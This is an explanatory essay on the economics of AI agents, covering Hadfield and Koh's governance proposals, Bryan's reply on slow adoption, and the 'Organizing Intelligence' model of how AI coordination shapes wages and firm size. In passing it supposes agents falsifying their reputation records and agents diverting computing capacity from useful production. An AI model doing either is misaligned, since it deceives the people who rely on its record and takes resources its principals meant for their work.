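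The argument depends on agents coordinating well in practice, and fast communication alone does not ensure this. Hadfield and Koh state it conditionally, and they note that agents may be hard for people to control or work with. (Koh returned to firm size in 2026 with a formal model, *Organizing Intelligence*.)

Copying also spreads mistakes. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when US share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. But according to a footnote in the September version, the automated traders had too little capacity to absorb a wave of selling. The crash is therefore stronger evidence that automated markets can be fragile than that identical agents will make identical errors.

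### Identity, liability and secrecy

Hadfield and Koh say that AI agents will need a registration system like those for people and companies, which they currently lack. Governments register people and companies because a contract is of little use if nobody can tell who made it. A firm, for example, generally has to register with a state before it can sue in that state's courts. Hadfield makes the same case for an "Agent ID" in an article for AI Frontiers.

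The harder question is who pays when an agent does damage. Hadfield and Koh discuss two approaches without choosing between them. The law could require each agent to have a registered person or company that is liable for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and an employer is usually liable only for acts within an employee's authority. If an agent is told only to make $1 million, it is unclear where its authority ends. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person, as it does with corporations. The agent could then be sued, but it would need its own assets for a court to seize.

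They are also undecided about how long an agent's record should last. Permanent records discourage cheating, but they could exclude an agent forever over one accident, or send all the business to a few agents with long histories. An agent might also falsify its record. They cite work by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, but sometimes survives if the players have medium lifespans.

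Governments may want to license agents for work in law or finance, as they license people. Hadfield and Koh cite Koh's work on the adaptive sandbox when they ask how such rules should change as evidence arrives. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a newer reason to doubt that competition alone will be enough. In its model, AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful production, and each decides how much partly by guessing what the others will do. The economy can therefore have more than one equilibrium, including one with less useful output and lower human welfare.

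Their most distinctive proposal is to give regulators and academic researchers information about the training data and methods that AI companies keep secret. Although a regulator can test a car without seeing how the factory works, Hadfield and Koh argue that testing an advanced AI model's outputs is not enough. Governments usually demand confidential information to check whether a firm is following a rule, but with AI they need it to find out what the rules should be. Economists have a much less developed account of trade secrets than of patents, so it is hard to say what harm forced disclosure would do. Even with access, regulators might learn little, since companies could manipulate what they share.

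### Bryan's reply and the evidence from 2026

The volume's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, state the chapter's claims more confidently than Hadfield and Koh do. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they credit the chapter with showing that agents differ from humans by "coordinating perfectly", and with providing a blueprint for governing them. Hadfield and Koh treated better coordination as a hypothetical and posed many of their ideas about institutions as questions.

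Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote the official reply, *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025). He accepts much of what Hadfield and Koh say about how agents could affect the economy, but argues that the actual effect will be much smaller than it could be, perhaps for many years.

Bryan ranks five obstacles from easiest to hardest. First, a user has to explain the task, and second, the agent has to try to do it. Third, it must succeed when others react to it. Fourth, it must get information and help from people or other agents. Finally, customers, suppliers and regulators must let it act. Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will overcome the first two. The other three depend on what he calls "architecture", the slow-changing features of an organization or society, such as its laws, reputations and managers' skills.

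He compares AI agents to electricity and the motor vehicle in 1885. A farmer then could have foreseen electric light and a faster trip to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps. Tractors also required new plows, trained mechanics, grain silos and bigger farms. Thirty years later, many farmers still had not received most of the benefit.

A car manufacturer that uses an agent to buy parts would have similar trouble. Workers might hide how much a new part would speed up their jobs, and managers might lobby the agent because their careers depend on its choice. The agent could draft a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, but it is not clear who would sign it.

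Consumer spending in 2026 is roughly what Bryan would expect. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, relays a *New York Times* report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, 2,000 times as much.

Growth has been extremely fast, though. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season. If Stripe's agent orders grew that much again, they would reach about $4 billion, a tenth of the 2025 total. Growth from almost nothing seldom continues at such a rate, but we can't infer much about the fifth season from a small share in the first. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology".

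Distrust is another reason for the low figures. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. If this is because people doubt that an agent will buy what they asked for, the obstacle is one of the two that Bryan set aside as technical.

His argument is mainly about organizations, and the evidence there is less direct. More than half of American firms in a 2025–26 survey by Baslandze and colleagues had invested in AI, according to a table of studies in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). In *How Organizations Use AI*, Tambe and Weeratunga (2026) studied ChatGPT business accounts through March 2026, including a sample of more than 1,500 organizations. They found that use was growing rapidly, but firms were still learning how to fit AI into their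 work. This agrees with Bryan's distinction between a chatbot, which workers can try on their own, and an agent, which may require the firm to reorganize. But both studies cover AI in general, so they can't show how much of the delay comes from organizations and how much from agents.

Hadfield and Koh make few predictions about timing, so slow adoption would not refute them. The conference organizers had asked authors to assume that extremely capable AI exists and to work out what follows. Bryan agrees with Hadfield and Koh that agents need new legal infrastructure. He says it must tie each agent to an owner, which they treat as only one option, and he wants it partly so that people can start using agents sooner. If he is right, governments have more time to design the rules than one would expect from the technology alone, and their choices will help determine how quickly agents spread.

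## "Organizing Intelligence" and the work at Google DeepMind

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues ask why rapid gains in AI capability have so far changed the economy so little. They answer that most tests compare one AI with one person, whereas in the economy organizations compete. A team of people with complementary skills can outperform a team of AI agents even if each agent is more capable than the average person.

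Alex Imas directs research at Google DeepMind on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Shane Legg co-founded the laboratory and is its chief AGI scientist. Two days before the paper came out, Imas, Legg and Koh published an essay on the same research, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), through Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute.

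"Organizing Intelligence" divides capabilities into two kinds, competence and coordination. Competence covers skills such as coding and writing, which raise a firm's output per worker at any size. Coordination covers capabilities that determine how productivity changes as the firm grows, such as communicating clearly and pursuing the firm's goals instead of one's own. If everyone at a firm became better at coding, the firm would produce more, but its best size would stay the same. Better coordination would also let it grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings outweighed the benefit of extra staff.

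People's skills are uneven, so firms can gain by combining them. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the researchers tested 100 people in six fields, from mathematics to culture. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The first result is surprising, since psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If skills were more closely correlated, firms would gain less from combining people.

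### Coders, writers and coordinators

The paper's main example has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both. On a separate scale for coordination, the coders and writers score 0.75 and the coordinators 0.97. Anyone who stays out of these firms takes an outside option worth 0.25.

A firm needs both coding and writing, so a shortage of either limits its performance. Imas and colleagues represent this by averaging each skill across the staff and defining the firm's competence as the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A firm of coders, with averages of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, much closer to 1 than to 9.

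Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, m, and their average coordination, c. With L for competence, the formula is:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of dealing with more colleagues. As long as c is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, and its decline eventually outweighs the gain.

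Output per worker peaks where one more worker raises it through the middle term by the same proportion as she lowers it through the last. This happens when 1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − c)/(1 + m), which gives a best size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. Competence does not appear in this formula, so it does not affect the best size. With c = 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6.

Six coders working together produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 if each works alone. Twelve coders would produce more in two firms of six than in one firm of twelve, where output would fall to 4.8 units each.

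If each firm instead has three coders and three writers, its average score is 5 at both tasks, so competence rises from 1.8 to 5. Coordination is still 0.75 and the best size is still six, but output per worker rises from 5.0 to 13.8. Buyers pay 0.3 per unit, so a coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although no coder is better at coding than before.

A coordinator looks like the worst worker in this economy when tested alone, and she would earn only 0.70 working by herself. Adding her to a balanced team of six lowers its average task skill from 5 to 4.43, but raises its average coordination from 0.75 to 0.78 and its best size to seven. The team's output rises from 82.7 to 91.0. In the model, a worker earns the value of her marginal output, which for a coordinator is 8.0 units, worth 2.41. By the paper's formula, about 0.88 of this wage comes from her own coding and writing, and the other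 1.53 comes from her effect on coordination.

### The four regimes

Now suppose that firms can also run identical copies of an AI agent, each with a compute cost of 1. The supply of talented people is limited, but a firm can run as many copies as it will pay for. The firms sell in two markets, a very large one and a niche in which the price falls to zero at 200 units. Imas and colleagues define four regimes of AI capability:

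- Minimal AGI at least matches the average person, working alone, in competence and coordination. It does not beat the best person at every task, and its coordination is below 1.
- Supercompetent AI beats every person at every task, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
- Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, but does not beat the best person at every task.
- ASI (artificial superintelligence) beats every person at every task and at coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

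They work out one case of each. "Specialists" here means the coders and writers.

| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an AI-only firm | – | 7 | 7 | no limit | no limit |
| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
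| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialists in work | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators in work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |

(The model allows fractions of a worker. A coordinator without work gets the outside option of 0.25.)

Under minimal AGI, a copy in an AI-only firm of seven produces about 4.9 units, so each unit costs 0.20 to make. Competition brings the price down from 0.30 to 0.20. People in well-matched teams still produce far more than AI copies do, so nobody loses their job, but specialists' wages fall by 30%.

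Supercompetent AI brings the price below 0.03. The specialists move to the niche market, and the coordinators go to work with AI. A coordinator has one-twelfth of a copy's task skill, which is worth 0.08 to the firm, but her coordination makes the copies around her more productive, which is worth another 0.39. She now earns more than a coder or a writer. Once AI is supercooperative, firms no longer need her coordination, and about half of the coordinators' work disappears.

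The table measures wages in units of the cost of running one copy, so it exaggerates how much poorer the specialists become. In every column, a specialist's wage buys about 14 units of what that specialist produces. Their pay falls relative to compute and anything else that has not become cheaper. The model leaves out the other things people buy, so it cannot show whether the specialists are worse off overall.

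Full employment of specialists under ASI is also fragile. An AI-only firm serving the whole niche would have a unit cost of about 0.0195, and a person who makes 13.8 units can match that only at a wage of 0.27 or less. If the outside option were 0.30 instead of 0.25, all twelve specialists would stop working. Imas and colleagues limit the result to AI near the threshold of ASI and do not consider how further improvements in AI would affect employment.

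### When coordination passes 1

The best size of an AI-only firm is 7 copies when coordination is 0.78, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 there is no best size, because output per copy keeps rising toward a ceiling as the firm grows. Above 1, output per copy rises without limit. If coordination is 1.6, doubling the number of copies in an already large firm roughly triples its output.

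In the general version of the model, Imas and colleagues prove that this changes the structure of large markets. If AI coordination is below 1, each firm's share of output shrinks toward zero as the market grows. If it is above 1, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market. Further gains in coordination can then make the giant firm smaller, because fewer copies can produce everything buyers want. Human firms can survive in small markets, where an AI firm cannot grow to the size at which it is cheapest.

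They call the extreme case a "firm singularity" and say that regulation, competition among AI providers and capacity constraints would probably prevent it in practice.

The model's assumptions about how a giant firm would behave are optimistic. In equilibrium every firm breaks even, and an outsider can replace the whole industry with any arrangement that leaves all consumers and workers at least as well off. The surviving industry is therefore the one that creates the most total value. A real firm with a whole market to itself might restrict output and raise prices, which the model does not allow.

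People can lose their jobs gradually or all at once. To show this, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1. In one case, AI coordination is 0.96 and people work alongside AI in a single niche firm. As AI task skill rises from 3 to 3.3, the firm steadily cuts the number of specialists from 4.6 to zero.

In the other case, AI task skill stays at 4, below a balanced human team's 5, while coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852, where an AI-only firm of 11 copies can produce as cheaply as a human firm of six. Just above that level, the human firms close and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. Tests of the AI's coding and writing would not have predicted this, because its scores stayed the same throughout.

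Changes in firms can also push wages up for a time. In another example, AI progress first makes firms larger, which makes human coordinators more valuable. Later, AI becomes good enough at coordination to make them less valuable. If firms had kept the same size and staff, the coordinators' wages would have fallen throughout.

### Comparison with the 2023 model of conglomerates

Firm size also jumps suddenly in the 2023 paper that Koh wrote with Jun Chen and Matthew Elliott, but for a different reason. As Koh summarizes that model, a firm's strength in a market depends on how many of the relevant capabilities it has. A firm with a capability that mapping, advertising and self-driving cars all need therefore has an advantage in all three, and the largest firm grows by merging into more industries. In *Organizing Intelligence*, the largest firm grows within one industry because AI copies become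 more productive in larger groups, a possibility that Koh raised in the chapter with Hadfield without formally modeling it.

Capabilities also combine differently in the two papers. In the 2023 model, a merger pools the merging firms' capabilities. In the newer model, capabilities belong to individual workers and the firm gets the average, so each new worker can raise or lower that average. This lets Imas and colleagues study who gets hired and at what wage.

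To foresee the 2023 kind of jump, a regulator would look for capabilities that many industries are starting to need, but for the newer kind she would need to know how well AI copies work together.

### Measuring how well AI agents coordinate

There is no agreed way to measure this. The paper cites experiments by Ord in which output grew as a power of the number of agents, with an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raised output by about 39% to 60%. In the example, this exponent corresponds to coordination in a large firm. On that reading, the AI in Ord's experiments coordinates less well than the example's minimal AGI, which has an exponent of 0.78. Imas and colleagues think the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams, because it ignores how much faster they can finish a job.

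Other studies they cite report that teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. That is evidence of poor coordination, but a failure rate can't be converted into a value of c. They propose new benchmarks that would increase the number of identical copies while holding the compute for each copy fixed. Coordination depends partly on incentives, and Columbia University lists mechanism design to align the behavior and preferences of AI agents among Koh's interests.

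Even good measurements couldn't establish that coordination is above 1, which by definition requires output to grow more than in proportion to the number of copies however large the firm becomes. An experiment with a hundred copies can't show that this holds for a million. The theorem about concentration applies to many production processes besides the one in the example, but its conclusion depends on AI passing the threshold.

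The example's exact numbers deserve less weight, because Imas and colleagues describe its formula as somewhat "ad hoc" and found the results for the four regimes by numerical search. They also say repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts. 新智元 nevertheless put the 30% fall in specialists' wages in its headline, describing it as the first blow from AI.

In a note on November 5, Imas predicted that the impact of AI will probably appear in wages before it appears in employment or market structure. The evidence in the paper only weakly supports this. Studies of occupations exposed to AI found that junior employment had fallen by 7.7–19%, while starting wages had fallen by 4.2%. Employment may have fallen more because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay, whereas wages in the model adjust freely.

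The evidence on firm size is also hard to interpret. Startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. Imas and colleagues consider this consistent with their model, but firm size in the model includes AI copies as well as people, so a startup with fewer employees could still be larger by that measure. Imas and colleagues recommend collecting data on both employees and AI copies.

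Bryan's competing explanation for the small effects so far is that organizations and institutions are slow to adapt. *Organizing Intelligence* cannot test this, because the economy in its model moves to a new equilibrium as soon as AI improves. If AI agents learned to work well together, Imas and colleagues would expect large AI firms to displace human ones in big markets, while Bryan would expect most of the change to come only after institutions had adapted.
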